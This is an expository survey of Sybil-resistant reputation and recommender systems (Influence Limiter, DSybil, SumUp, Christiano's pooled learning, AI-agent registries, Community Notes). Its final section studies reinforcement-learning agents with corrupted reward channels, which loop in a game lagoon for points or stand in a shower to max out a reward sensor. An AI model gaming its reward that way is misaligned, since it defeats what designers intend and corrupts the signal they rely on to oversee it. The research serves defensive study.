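Peers who share a file can ignore rare versions of it only because they know roughly how many peers are honest. A public website has no such estimate if anyone can open another account for free. Digg, a news site popular in the 2000s, let users vote for stories and recommended those with many votes. Resnick and Sami mention a side market where people could buy votes for their articles (*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, 2008).

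In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur distinguishes an entity, such as a person or a computer, from the identities it presents to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities, known as Sybil identities. Copies of one AI model that vote as separate evaluators can cause a similar problem.

Counting votes fails when fake accounts outnumber real voters. If 1,000 honest people vote on a story, an adversary can open a million accounts and push the honest fraction α below 0.1%. A method that needs α to stay above a fixed level then gives no protection.

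A website could make fake accounts harder to create by requiring each account to solve a puzzle that takes a minute of computing. Douceur shows that an adversary with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest user can still pass for 100 users. Unless the site tests every account at the same moment, one computer can also solve the puzzles one after another and collect any number of accounts. If the site instead accepts new accounts that three existing accounts vouch for, an adversary with three accounts can approve any number of others. Douceur concludes that a large system can rule out Sybil attacks only with a trusted authority that checks identities, such as an agency that issues certificates.

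### The reader's own verdict

A recommender can track how useful each account has been to a particular reader, Alice, instead of counting accounts. After Alice reads a story, she knows whether she liked it. The recommender can trust her verdict because no number of fake accounts can change it. It can then compare her verdict with the earlier votes and give more weight to the accounts that helped. This lets it learn from a few honest voters among a huge number of fake ones.

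Some trusted starting point of this kind is necessary. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function can withstand Sybil attacks. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of ratings among accounts, not on which accounts they are. By the usual symmetry argument, it must give the same reputations to the honest community and to a fake copy whose accounts praise one another in the same pattern. Alice's verdicts distinguish the two because the adversary cannot copy Alice.

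### Limiting each account to the help it has given

Resnick and Sami's method, the Influence Limiter, predicts how much Alice will like each item and updates the prediction as ratings arrive. It records how far each rating moved the prediction. When Alice later rates the item, the method calculates how much each move reduced or increased the error.

Each account has an allowance, which is the most harm it can do on the next item. The allowance starts at c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand and c is the total net damage allowed from them. It rises when the account reduces the error and falls when the account increases it. An account's total harm can therefore never exceed its past help by more than c/n, so n fake accounts can do at most c in net damage.

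Suppose Alice's verdict is 1 if she likes an item and 0 if she doesn't, and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the verdict. One way to stay within an account's allowance is to move the prediction only part of the way toward the account's vote. If the prediction is 0.5 and an account with an allowance of 0.2 votes for the item, the prediction moves 20% of the way to 1, from 0.5 to 0.6. If Alice likes the item, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and the allowance rises to 0.29. If she dislikes it, the error rises to 0.36 and the allowance falls to 0.09.

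With n = 1,000 and c = 1, each account starts with an allowance of 0.001. All 1,000 fake accounts together can then add at most 1 to the total error over every item Alice ever rates, which is the error from one completely wrong prediction. This bound holds regardless of how many raters are honest, under some technical conditions on the attack.

Honest newcomers start with the same tiny allowance, so at first the system ignores most of what they know. Suppose fully following one rater would reduce the error by 0.1 per item on average. That rater's allowance then grows by roughly 10% with each item and takes about 73 items to rise from 0.001 to 1. If the system has to withstand a million fake accounts, the rater starts at 0.000001 and needs about 145 items. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information lost from each honest rater is at most of order log(n/c).

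### Why the loss is unavoidable

Resnick and Sami also prove that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, lose information of order log(n/c) from every honest rater. Their proof uses fake accounts that guess at random.

Suppose 1,000 fake accounts toss a coin to decide whether to like or dislike each item. After ten items, about one of them will have agreed with Alice every time. Its record is identical to that of an honest rater who shares her taste perfectly, so the system cannot yet trust either. With a million fake accounts, nearly 1,000 will have a perfect record after ten items, and it takes about 20 items to reduce that number to one. Each time the number of fake accounts doubles, honest raters have to prove themselves on one more item.

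An adversary with unlimited accounts can create any number of perfect records of any length. To limit the damage from these accounts, a recommender would have to ignore every honest rater forever, which would make it useless.

The Influence Limiter bounds only the damage to the prediction right after a rating. But most recommenders also use each rating to interpret later ones. A fake rating might make two unrelated stories look similar, so that honest votes for one later raise the prediction for the other. The method would attribute that error to the honest voters. Resnick and Sami left this problem open. They consider it a more serious threat than similar tricks in financial markets, because recommenders usually follow well-known formulas and an attacker can work out in advance how a rating will affect them.

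### Trust only for votes that were needed

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) aims to limit the number of bad stories a recommender gives a user, Alice. It assumes that some honest voters, called guides, share her taste and rarely or never vote for stories she would find bad. DSybil is not given the guides' identities. All other voters, including honest people with different tastes, may behave in any way.

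Every account starts with zero trust. If the voters for a story have a combined trust of at least 1, DSybil recommends that story. When several stories pass this threshold it may recommend any of them, and when none does it picks one at random. Alice's verdict then changes the voters' trust:

| Alice's verdict | Combined trust before she read the story | Change in the voters' trust |
|---|---|---|
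| Good | Below 1 | Voters with no trust share half a point equally, then every voter's trust doubles |
| Good | 1 or more | None |
| Bad | Any | Every voter's trust halves |

Suppose Alice reads a randomly chosen story with 1,000 voters, all of them new, and likes it. The voters split half a point of trust, so each gets 0.0005, which then doubles to 0.001. If one of them is a guide, ten more doublings bring that guide's trust above 1, and DSybil will then recommend any story the guide votes for. If 10 billion accounts split the half point, the guide needs 34 doublings after the first instead of ten. Multiplying the number of accounts by 10 million therefore adds only 24 doublings.

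The second row of the table stops fake accounts from gaining trust too easily. Once a story passes the threshold, DSybil recommends either it or another story that has passed, so extra votes for it don't help Alice. If those votes still earned trust, M fake accounts could all vote for every good story. After a number of rounds proportional to log M, each account could push a bad story past the threshold alone, and Alice might read M bad stories.

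DSybil's rule limits the trust that fake accounts can gain from any one story. The voters for a story below the threshold have less than one point between them, so doubling their trust adds less than one point, and the newcomers' share adds a little more. When Alice reads a bad story that passed the threshold, its voters lose at least half a point between them. The fake accounts can therefore get only a few bad stories recommended for each good story that Alice finds at random.

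Fake accounts can use the rule to prevent guides from earning trust, by adding their votes to a good story that guides support and pushing it past the threshold. But this uses trust the fake accounts already have, and it makes DSybil recommend a good story.

### How many bad stories get through

Alice's total number of bad recommendations is at most on the order of D log M. M is the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one story. D is the smallest number of guides who between them voted for a large share of the good stories, such as 60%.

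D matters because each guide needs only a limited number of doublings. Suppose D is 5, M is 10 billion and half of the stories are good. The five guides need at most 36 doublings each, or 180 in all. A random story has a 30% chance of being good and having a vote from one of these guides, so Alice needs about 600 random picks on average. About half of those are bad, and the fake accounts can add a few more bad picks for each good one.

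Yu and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than DSybil in the worst case. When half of the stories are good, the lower bound is about ½D log₂M, which is 82 bad recommendations in the example. Several changes to DSybil that look harmless could make the number of bad recommendations grow in proportion to M, such as adding a fixed amount of trust for each good vote instead of doubling it, or always choosing the story with the most trusted voters when none has reached the threshold.

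Guides can make occasional mistakes. A vote for a bad story halves a guide's trust, but one more doubling restores it, so each mistake adds only a constant to the bound.

A site can resist more fake accounts if its honest users vote more often, and this helps more than adding honest users. If every guide votes for twice as many stories, roughly half as many guides can cover the same share, which halves D and the bound. Doubling the number of honest users who vote in the same way removes only about one of each guide's 36 doublings.

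### A test with Digg's voting records

Yu and colleagues collected a year of votes from Digg, with 496,622 users, 36,103 stories and nearly 45 million votes. They assumed that a random 1% of users shared Alice's taste. Even then, fewer than five guides covered 60% of the stories. If every user had voted equally often, covering that many would have taken at least 240 guides. D, the number of guides needed, was so small because a few people vote on very many stories, a pattern also found in ratings of films and books. D stayed at about five when they removed the 100 most active voters.

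They then calculated how an attack would affect Alice if she picked 20 stories a day from 100 good ones and 100 bad ones. Each good story had 1,239 honest voters on average, of whom about 12 shared her taste. Even if each story received 10 billion fake votes, leaving about one honest voter in eight million, at most about 12% of her recommendations would be bad, compared with 50% if she chose at random.

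The 12% is a limit derived from the theorem and the voting records, and no simulated attack reached it. Without an attack, the error rate was 1.3%. The limit falls to about 6% if Alice has used DSybil for a day before the attack starts, and to about 4% after a month, because the guides have already earned some trust. The limit is 3.8% if 10% of users share her taste, even when the attack starts on the first day.

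The 12% is also an average over a year, or about 870 bad stories out of 7,220. The theorem limits the total number of bad stories but not when they arrive, so Alice's first weeks could be much worse. The test also depends on the choice of guides. Real people with similar tastes may vote on a narrower range of stories than a random 1% of users, although Alice only needs them to cover the stories she likes.

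### Unlimited accounts, limited votes

Yu and colleagues describe DSybil as able to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, but its guarantee requires M, the number of fake votes on any one story, to be finite. This requirement is why the guarantee doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's impossibility result. An adversary can open new accounts forever, because an account without trust has no influence. But if an unlimited number could vote on the same story, each guide's share of the half point would shrink to zero, and no number of doublings would be enough.

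The Influence Limiter limits the total damage to c but loses information from honest raters. DSybil makes more bad recommendations as the number of fake votes grows. The lost information and the number of bad recommendations both grow with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts, and both become infinite if that number does.

DSybil therefore needs some limit on fake votes, but a loose one is enough. Yu and colleagues suggest that once any story receives more than a threshold number of votes, such as one billion, every account should be required to solve a new one-minute puzzle each week. If people can vote on a story for only one week, an adversary would need about a million hijacked computers to cast 10 billion votes on it. Requiring only one puzzle, when the account opens, would not work because the adversary could solve puzzles for years and save up the accounts, as Douceur warned.

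An adversary may have far more computing power than honest users, but this matters less when the damage grows slowly with the number of fake votes. With 100 times as many computers, the adversary could cast a trillion votes on each story, and the limit on bad recommendations in the Digg test would rise only from about 12% to 14%.

### Accounts that behave well and then betray

Many websites put new accounts through a trial period, but this gives little protection because an adversary can build up a good record and then exploit it. If an account gains influence after voting for ten good stories, an adversary can cast ten honest votes and lie on the eleventh. The site ignores votes from accounts on trial, so Alice gets no benefit from the ten honest ones.

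The Influence Limiter lets an account harm Alice only slightly more than it has already helped her. An account that has reduced her total error by 3 can later increase it by at most 3.001, so over the account's lifetime she loses at most 0.001. DSybil gives an account trust only for voting for a good story that did not yet have enough support, and halves that trust when the account votes for a bad one. In one of Yu and colleagues' simulated attacks, fake accounts alternated between supporting good and bad stories. The most damaging pattern was five days of good votes followed by one day of bad ones, but it still did less harm than the calculated limit.

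These guarantees count every error equally. An adversary could recommend good films for months to gain influence, then promote one fraudulent investment that makes Alice lose far more than the films were worth to her. Tran, Min and colleagues, in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Rating* (2009), use only negative feedback in their system, SumUp, arguing that an adversary could otherwise gain voting power by being truthful about items it doesn't care about.

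### Newcomers and abandoned accounts

An adversary can also abandon an account with a bad record and open a new one, which is known as whitewashing. If DSybil gave every new account a thousandth of a point of trust, an adversary could use 1,000 accounts to push one bad story past the threshold, abandon them, and repeat the attack indefinitely with new accounts.

Prost argues that a new identity must be worth less than a damaged one, or people will abandon any identity that loses its reputation. The Influence Limiter does not meet this condition, because a new account can do c/n of harm while one that has used up its allowance can do none. Its limit on total damage holds only if n includes every account the adversary ever opens. If the designer planned for 1,000 fake accounts and the adversary opens 10,000, the limit rises tenfold.

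In DSybil, a new account has no influence until it has voted for a good story that Alice found without enough help. All the new accounts that vote for that story, including those of honest newcomers, split half a point of trust, so opening more accounts doesn't increase the total. A million fake accounts can leave a new guide with almost no trust, and the guide then needs about 20 doublings to catch up. The ease of creating accounts therefore hurts honest people too, because DSybil cannot distinguish a newcomer from a cheat who has returned under a new name.

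### Counting votes through social links

SumUp uses friendships to limit fake votes. Creating accounts is easy, but persuading real people to trust them takes effort. Every vote has to reach the vote collector through a chain of trust links, and most links can carry only one vote. A million fake accounts connected to the honest network through ten links can usually deliver only about ten votes.

Links near the collector must carry more votes than others, or honest votes would block one another. SumUp gives the collector a limited number of tickets to distribute outwards, and each ticket lets a link carry one more vote. An adversary close to the collector may receive some tickets, so SumUp sends fewer along links that have carried bad votes before. In tests on several social networks, it collected more than 80% of honest votes when the number of voters stayed within the system's set limit.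 On Digg, it found hundreds of suspicious articles, and a manual check of a sample suggested that at least half had strong signs of a Sybil attack.

Yu and colleagues object that this protection may be too weak for recommendations, because few honest users vote on any one story. Suppose 1% of a site's million honest users vote on a story. If an adversary takes over 1,000 users with ten links each, the fake accounts behind those links can cast about 10,000 votes, as many as the honest voters. DSybil does not need honest votes to outnumber fake ones, but it works only for people who use the site long enough to give it enough verdicts.

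### Reputation among AI agents and fact-checkers

Public registries now let AI agents rate one another, often with no reliable way to check the ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined one such registry, which runs on several blockchains, and flagged reviewers whose accounts appeared to share a funding source. According to *AgentValve* (2026), removing their feedback left between 16% and 87% of rated agents with no ratings, depending on the blockchain. The median fee for submitting feedback was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain.

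In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use payments as evidence instead. They studied 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, by AI agents to online services. Anduin rates an unfamiliar service for a particular buyer based on where other customers of the buyer's current services spend money. A fake customer can pay a fake service almost for free, because the money stays with the adversary. But to influence the rating, the fake customer must also spend real money at a service the buyer already uses.

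In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating Anduin's ratings cost about 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that counts shared customers. That may still be cheap, since the average buyer in the full dataset spent only about $37 over five months, and 20% of that is about $7. The guarantee also assumes that the adversary controls none of the services the buyer already pays. A payment is weaker evidence than Alice's verdict, because a buyer may pay for a service and be disappointed. Ramji and colleagues tested how well Anduin predicted which new service a buyer would pay next, not whether the buyer was satisfied. One version ranked the right service first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a simple count of customers.

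Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts on X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so an adversary can make some accounts look left-wing and others right-wing, then have them all support the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) estimates from past data that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes past the consensus threshold. X has since deployed an additional filter developed in that research. Community Notes also filters out raters it classifies as unhelpful, but *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that this filter can fail when there are bad raters, and concluded that the system needs an outside check.

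*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) gives each rater a quality score instead. In one test, it corrupted up to 100,000 of 172,780 active raters, or 58%. A randomly chosen honest rater still scored higher than a randomly chosen corrupted one at least 95% of the time. The corrupted raters were not working together, so this result does not break the majority barrier. A third of them voted along ideological lines, a third voted at random and a third called every note helpful. Even at 58% corruption, honest raters were more than twice as numerous as any one of these groups.

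Prost proposes a system for ranking scientific papers and their authors that uses the lowest of several reputation measures, so an adversary has to raise all of them at once. Some of the measures rely on limits on human time. For example, a 7,000-word paper takes about half an hour to read at a typical speed, so a reviewer who submits an assessment after five minutes has probably not read it. Such limits work only if identities are hard to obtain, because an adversary with 100 accounts can claim 100 times as many hours.

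Nobody has built this system yet. In Prost's simulations, large networks of fake accounts lost rank under this rule, but the ranking of honest accounts also matched their quality less closely. The simulated system could also rarely settle whether a criticism was justified, because the necessary evidence was seldom available. Alice can judge a news story as soon as she has read it, while a scientific claim may take years to check.

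DSybil and the Influence Limiter keep a separate record for each reader, and their protection depends on how often that reader gives feedback. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) instead gives a guarantee that holds for every group of honest users at once.

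## Protecting every group of honest users in an online marketplace

The Influence Limiter and DSybil protect a reader who repeatedly sees votes from the same accounts. In a large marketplace, a shopper may never see two reviews by the same person, so shoppers can learn much more by pooling their experience. *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (Christiano, 2017) studies how a service can pool users' experience when some of them lie.

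Each time a user looks for a product, the service recommends a merchant, and the user reports how the purchase went. The service can identify each user. It has a fixed set of recommendation rules, such as "pick the cheapest merchant" or "pick the fastest delivery", and the goal is to do nearly as well as the best one.

Many services use clues such as the wording of a review or the age of an account to look for manipulators, and keep their methods secret. Christiano wants guarantees that hold even if the manipulators know how the algorithm works and coordinate their lies.

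### Why minimizing the total reported loss fails

Suppose 1,000 users make 10 purchases each. Merchant A serves customers well and merchant B cheats them, but B has hired 900 of the users. The 100 honest users report a loss of 0 for A and 1 for B, and the other 900 report the opposite. If the service always recommends A, the total reported loss is 9,000. If it always recommends B, the total is only 1,000, so a service that minimizes the total will always recommend B, and B will cheat every honest user ten times.

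Christiano therefore counts only the losses of a group H of honest users. Their regret is their total loss minus what they would have lost if they had all followed the single best rule for H. The service can't calculate this regret because it doesn't know who is in H, but it can still guarantee that the regret will be low.

One safe method is to learn separately for each user, so that liars spoil only their own recommendations. But then nobody benefits from anyone else's experience. Each user's regret is about √(k log M), where k is the number of decisions per user and M is the number of rules (Christiano 2016, *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*). If the service knew who was in H, it could pool their reports, which would divide the number inside the square root by the size of H. With 1,000 rules, 100 decisions each and 10,000 honest users, that would reduce each user's regret from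 about 26 to 0.26. The aim is to get most of this benefit without knowing who is in H.

### Choosing the users for each rule

In the standard method for a single learner, every rule has a weight. The service picks a rule with probability proportional to its weight, then raises the weights of rules that did better than average and lowers the others. Manipulators can lower the weights of good rules by reporting high losses for them.

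Manipulators could do no harm if each good rule were inactive whenever one of them was shopping, because the service ignores an inactive rule and leaves its weight unchanged. To cover every possible group of honest users, the service could make a copy of each rule for every group, active only when a member of that group is shopping, but 100 users can form about 10³⁰ groups.

Christiano instead gives each rule its own learning algorithm, which sets how active the rule is for each user on a scale from 0 to 1. This second algorithm tries to make the rule's weight grow as fast as possible, so it reduces the rule's activity for users who report that the rule does worse than average. In the example, "pick A" soon becomes inactive for the 900 users working for B but stays active for the 100 honest ones. The service ends up recommending B to B's accomplices and A to everyone else.

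In one version, every rule starts out fully active for everyone. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring a correction term, each report that a rule did worse than average by 1 lowers its activity for that user by 5 percentage points. After 20 reports, the rule is inactive for that user. By then the user has done about as much harm as 10 lies told while the rule was fully active, and further lies have no effect. A user who first supports the rule can lie for longer, but the extra lies only cancel the earlier help, much as in the Influence Limiter.

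The proof that this works has two steps:

1. No rule can do much better than the service as a whole on the decisions for which it is active. If it did, its weight would grow until the service mostly followed it.
2. The second algorithm does nearly as well for the rule as making it active for exactly the users in H.

Suppose some rule would have served H much better than the service did. By the second step, that rule must also have done much better than the service while it was active, which contradicts the first step.

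### Why the guarantee covers every group

The algorithm never uses H, which appears only in the proof, so a single run satisfies the guarantee for every possible H. If some users want low prices and others want fast delivery, "pick the cheapest merchant" can become inactive for the second group but stay active for the first. If the honest users divide into m groups with different tastes, each user's extra regret over k decisions is about √(k log m), or about 13 for 100 decisions and five groups.

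The guarantee also applies to B's accomplices, who get the recommendations they claim to want, so the service never has to decide which group is honest. The majority barrier prevents a learner from finding one right answer for everyone, but this service can give different answers to different users. It treats each user's own reports as trusted data about what suits that user, like Alice's verdicts on the news.

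### Recording who belongs together

The simplest version of the second algorithm learns about each user separately. But if a rule suits someone's friends, it probably suits that person too. To use this information, Christiano gives each rule a matrix with a row and a column for every user. Each entry estimates how likely two users are to belong to the same group.

Keeping these estimates fully consistent would take too much computation. If Ann and Bo belong together with probability 0.7, and so do Bo and Cy, then Ann and Cy must belong together with probability at least 0.4. Christiano requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, a looser condition that is much easier to work with. In its simplest form, this condition would allow the entry for Ann and Cy to be 0 here, but not if the other two entries were both 1. The proof shows that this partial consistency is enough.

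The algorithm also favours matrices that put friends in the same group. A report from one user then changes the estimates for that user's friends as well, so the service can learn something about people who have not bought anything yet.

### What the manipulators cost

If most users are honest, the manipulators add about √(k(1 − α)) to each user's regret, where 1 − α is the fraction of users who are manipulators. For a service that knows users' social links, the dissertation's introduction replaces 1 − α with s, the share of honest users' links that lead to manipulators. This share can be far smaller than 1 − α, which is also why SumUp counts votes through friendships.

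The full theorem adds a term of (log d)/d to s, where d is the number of friends per user. The table assumes that 10% of users are manipulators and 0.1% of honest users' links lead to them. All constants are set to 1.

| Decisions per user | Extra regret without links | With links, leaving out the term for d | With links and 100 friends each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
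| 10,000 | 32 | 3.2 | 22 |

Without links, the extra regret per decision falls from 0.32 for a single decision to 0.003 after 10,000. When each user has 100 friends, the extra term in the version with links is 46 times as large as s, and the links reduce the bound by only about a third, although Christiano says that this version is already meaningful for a user's first decision. He sees no statistical reason why the extra term could not shrink to 1/d, which would bring the first entry in the last column down to about 0.1. It can't shrink further in general, because if users form separate circles of about d friends and only one person in each circle ever shops, the links provide no useful information.

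Christiano shows that when honest users are a minority, the extra regret for each of them is about √(k log(1/α)), where k is the number of decisions each user makes and α is the fraction of users who are honest. In a service with a million users who make 100 decisions each, the extra regret is about 15 if 10% of users are honest and 21 if 1% are. This regret rises slowly as the honest fraction falls, with no jump at one half.

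No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the users form 1/α equal groups with unrelated tastes. Even if a new user knows which rule is best for each group, they still have to find out which of the 1/α rules to follow, which adds about √(k log(1/α)) to their regret. For the same reason, pooling is no better than learning alone once there are as many groups as rules, as with 1,000 rules and one honest user in 1,000.

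### When users report only on what they bought

These bounds assume that after each purchase the service learns how every rule's recommendation would have turned out. In a real marketplace, users can usually report only on the merchant they chose. Christiano extends the method to this case, but the guarantee is of little use until each user has made more decisions than there are merchants, by which time users could have tried every merchant themselves.

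*Competitive Collaborative Learning* (Awerbuch and Kleinberg, 2005) achieves a much better result by making a stronger assumption, that honest users with the same tastes would get the same average quality from the same merchant at the same time. Each honest user's average regret falls to any chosen small constant in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. According to a talk abstract for the paper, earlier methods took time proportional to that size. Each user learns either to choose a good merchant or to copy one other user, who may in turn be copying someone else.

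Copying works only if a merchant who treated one customer well will treat similar customers well. A dishonest merchant could violate this assumption by treating similar customers differently. Christiano proves that without this assumption, no algorithm can match Awerbuch and Kleinberg's result.

Suppose there are 100 merchants and each user makes 50 purchases. A coin toss decides whether a user's first purchase from each merchant goes well, and every later purchase from that merchant goes badly. Whatever the service recommends, at least half of each user's purchases will go badly on average.

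Since each user can try at most half of the merchants, there is at least one merchant that at least half of the users never tried. That merchant would have treated about half of those users well on a first purchase. Let H be the users it would have treated well. A rule that always picked this merchant would have had no recorded loss on H, because no one in H ever bought from it. Yet the users in H still lost on a substantial share of their actual purchases. Nothing one user learned could have helped another, because the coin tosses were independent.

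### Deciding whether to deal with someone

In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, which Christiano first released in 2014, users decide whether to accept each proposed deal with a merchant or another user, rather than choosing among merchants. The paper's main example is a community where people can do one another favours. The giver loses 1 from each favour, and the receiver gains more than 1 on average. But the receiver sometimes gains nothing, so others can't tell a favour that happened to bring no benefit from one that the giver never did or one that the receiver denies having received.

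The protocol keeps a matrix with the probability that it will let each pair of users deal with each other. At first, it allows every deal. After each deal, a learning algorithm outputs a rate J for joining each pair and a rate C for cutting them apart. The new probability is P − CP + J(1 − P), where P is the old one. If P is 0.8, C is 0.1 and J is 0.05, the probability falls to 0.73.

The algorithm learns *changes* to the matrix, because choosing the best matrix for everyone would again mean maximizing a total that manipulators can distort. If the users in H would have done much better by dealing only with each other, then joining every pair in H and cutting H off from outsiders would have been a clear improvement. The algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed change of this kind, and the proof shows that it cannot miss such a large improvement for any H.

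Because a favour benefits only one side, the protocol also tracks favours with a digital currency. Users who receive more than they give run low on it, and the protocol then gives less weight to their benefits. This works if any two honest users are equally likely to be able to help each other.

If there are N users and every payoff is between −ρ and ρ, the honest users together earn at most about ρ∛(NT²) less over T rounds than they would by dealing only with each other. No protocol can guarantee a loss smaller than about ρ√(NT). With 1,000 rounds per user, these bounds are about 100ρ and 32ρ per user.

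The lower bound holds because some groups of users do well by luck. Suppose every deal is a fair coin toss between gaining 1 and losing 1. No protocol has a positive expected profit, but some users will happen to do well in their deals with one another. These users would have profited by dealing only with each other, although nobody could have identified them in advance.

According to the published abstract, the system works even when a large majority of users are malicious, and it approaches the best behaviour after a constant number of deals per user. "Constant" means that the number does not depend on the size of the community, but it can still be very large. Suppose half of the users are honest and each favour has a 50% chance of giving the receiver 4. With constants set to 1, guaranteeing honest users half of the ideal benefit takes about 33,000 rounds per user. If only 10% are honest,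 it takes about 500 million, because there are fewer honest users to share the loss and fewer useful deals between them. A protocol that matched the lower bound would need about 1,000 rounds in the first case and 640,000 in the second.

Social links can reduce the loss here too. When users decide whether to deal with merchants, the dissertation's bound on each user's loss after k decisions is about k^(2/3) without links, or about 22 after 100 decisions. With the links and friends assumed in the table, the bound falls to about 8.

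### What the guarantees take for granted

Users must be able to judge their own outcomes. If a merchant sells a convincing fake, honest users may report that they are satisfied, and the service will keep recommending that merchant. Under the accept-or-reject protocol, users must also know what else they could have done, because a good film counts as a loss if the user would otherwise have watched a great one.

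Accounts need lasting identities, because a rule's activity for an account depends on that account's past reports. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* assumes verifiable identities and acknowledges that its bounds are too weak to discourage an attacker who can easily create many accounts. It suggests that newcomers could pay a deposit before each deal with an established user and get it back if the deal goes well. The deposit would have to be at least ρ, the most the established user could lose.

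The guarantees also become useful only over many decisions, and the accept-or-reject protocol assumes that users make these decisions one at a time. If many deals are in progress at once, a manipulator can cheat several people before the first report arrives, so the protocol's loss can grow in proportion to the number of simultaneous deals.

Users don't always have a reason to be honest. In the version where users deal with each other, the protocol evens out their payoffs, so someone who slightly understates a benefit receives more compensation. Christiano notes that, by an economics theorem of Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, no protocol can in general achieve the full guarantee if every user acts purely in their own interest.

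Both methods also require a lot of computation. The simpler one needs a weight for every rule-user pair, or a billion weights for 1,000 rules and a million users. The accept-or-reject method has to solve a large optimization problem after every decision, which takes time that grows faster than the square of the number of users. Christiano hopes that a faster method based on random walks could replace it, and leaves open how to apply what is learned about users on one service to another.

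## An agent whose reward signal is corrupted

Christiano's methods rely on users to judge their own purchases correctly. A robot that learns from rewards similarly relies on its reward sensor. If the sensor fails in one place, the robot may learn to go there as often as it can.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state, such as a room in a house or a position in a game, and takes an action that may lead to another state. It also receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible over time.

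*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which is the only reward the agent sees. The two differ in a corrupt state. In one of the paper's examples, an agent playing a boat-racing game found that it could score by circling in a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, although it lost every race. In another, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

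More visits to the shower would not reduce the error, because every visit gives the same false reading. The designers also cannot assume that errors are small, because in both examples the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero or close to it.

In this model, each state is a contributor that provides feedback only about itself. Regret is measured against the best policy for the true rewards.

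### Why no policy works against every kind of corruption

If the true rewards and the corruption can be anything, no policy can guarantee much. The proof pairs any world with a second one in which each true reward r, between 0 and 1, is replaced with 1 − r, and the corruption is changed so that every state still shows the same observed reward. For example, a kitchen with a true and observed reward of 0.9 in the first world has a true reward of 0.1 in the second, but its observed reward is still 0.9.

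The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, as in the general symmetry argument. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, and so to 100 over 100 steps.

Suppose the best policy in the first world would earn 90 over those 100 steps and the worst would earn 10. In the mirror world the two policies swap places, so the best total there is also 90. An agent that earns 70 in the first world earns 30 in the mirror world, so its regret is 20 in the first and 60 in the second. Whatever the agent does, its two regrets add up to 80, so its regret is at least 40 in one of the worlds.

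In general, let M be the most that any policy could earn in the first world, m the least, and G the amount the agent earns there. The agent's regret is M − G in the first world and G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. The largest regret any policy could have in the first world is also M − m. If we choose the first world to make M − m as large as possible, it follows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

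The robot might suspect that the shower's high reading is false. But the kitchen's reading could be the false one, and the robot can't tell which it is without more information.

### Two corrupt states are enough

Everitt and colleagues next assume that at most q states are corrupt. They also make the task easy by assuming that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common, with at least half of the states truly worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on.

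They then consider an agent that reasons about corruption. It starts with beliefs about which worlds are likely and treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward, which it tries to maximize. Even this agent can do almost as badly as possible when only two states are corrupt.

Suppose 100 rooms show rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. The agent visits them all, distrusts the one that shows 1.00, and settles in the one that shows 0.95. Its observations would be the same if that room were really worth 0.01, the room that shows 0.01 were really worth 1, and the other 98 showed their true rewards. In that case, the agent would get 0.99 less than the best possible reward at every step and never find out.

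If the agent preferred a different room, the same argument would apply to that room. An agent that goes where the observed reward is highest can fail in the same way. The theorem concerns the worst case, so an agent with accurate beliefs about which rooms are likely to be corrupt may do much better.

Two false reports out of 100 can ruin the agent because it receives a report on each reward from only one room, so the accurate reports from the other 98 rooms cannot correct the false ones. If all 100 reports were votes on a single question, two false ones would hardly affect the result.

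### Learning about a state from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another. A robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful. It could also learn from stories about what people value, or from careful human evaluations in the lab. A faulty sensor in the shower may distort everything the robot learns there without affecting what it learns in the kitchen.

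Suppose there are two states, A and B, each truly worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt:

| | Observed in A | Observed in B | True rewards of A and B that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | A is worth 0 | B is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| Decoupled feedback | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false, and the agent can rule out only the possibility that both are false. With decoupled feedback, any answer other than "A is worth 0 and B is worth 1" would mean that both states were corrupt.

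The agent was lucky that the two states agreed. If they had disagreed, it would have known that one was corrupt but not which, and it would have needed a third state to settle the matter. In general, with at most q corrupt states, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either

- from at least one state that it knows to be safe, or
- from more than 2q states.

A safe state always reports the true reward, so all the true reports agree. If at most q reports are false, the true ones outnumber them whenever there are more than 2q states. If q is 2, for example, five states are enough.

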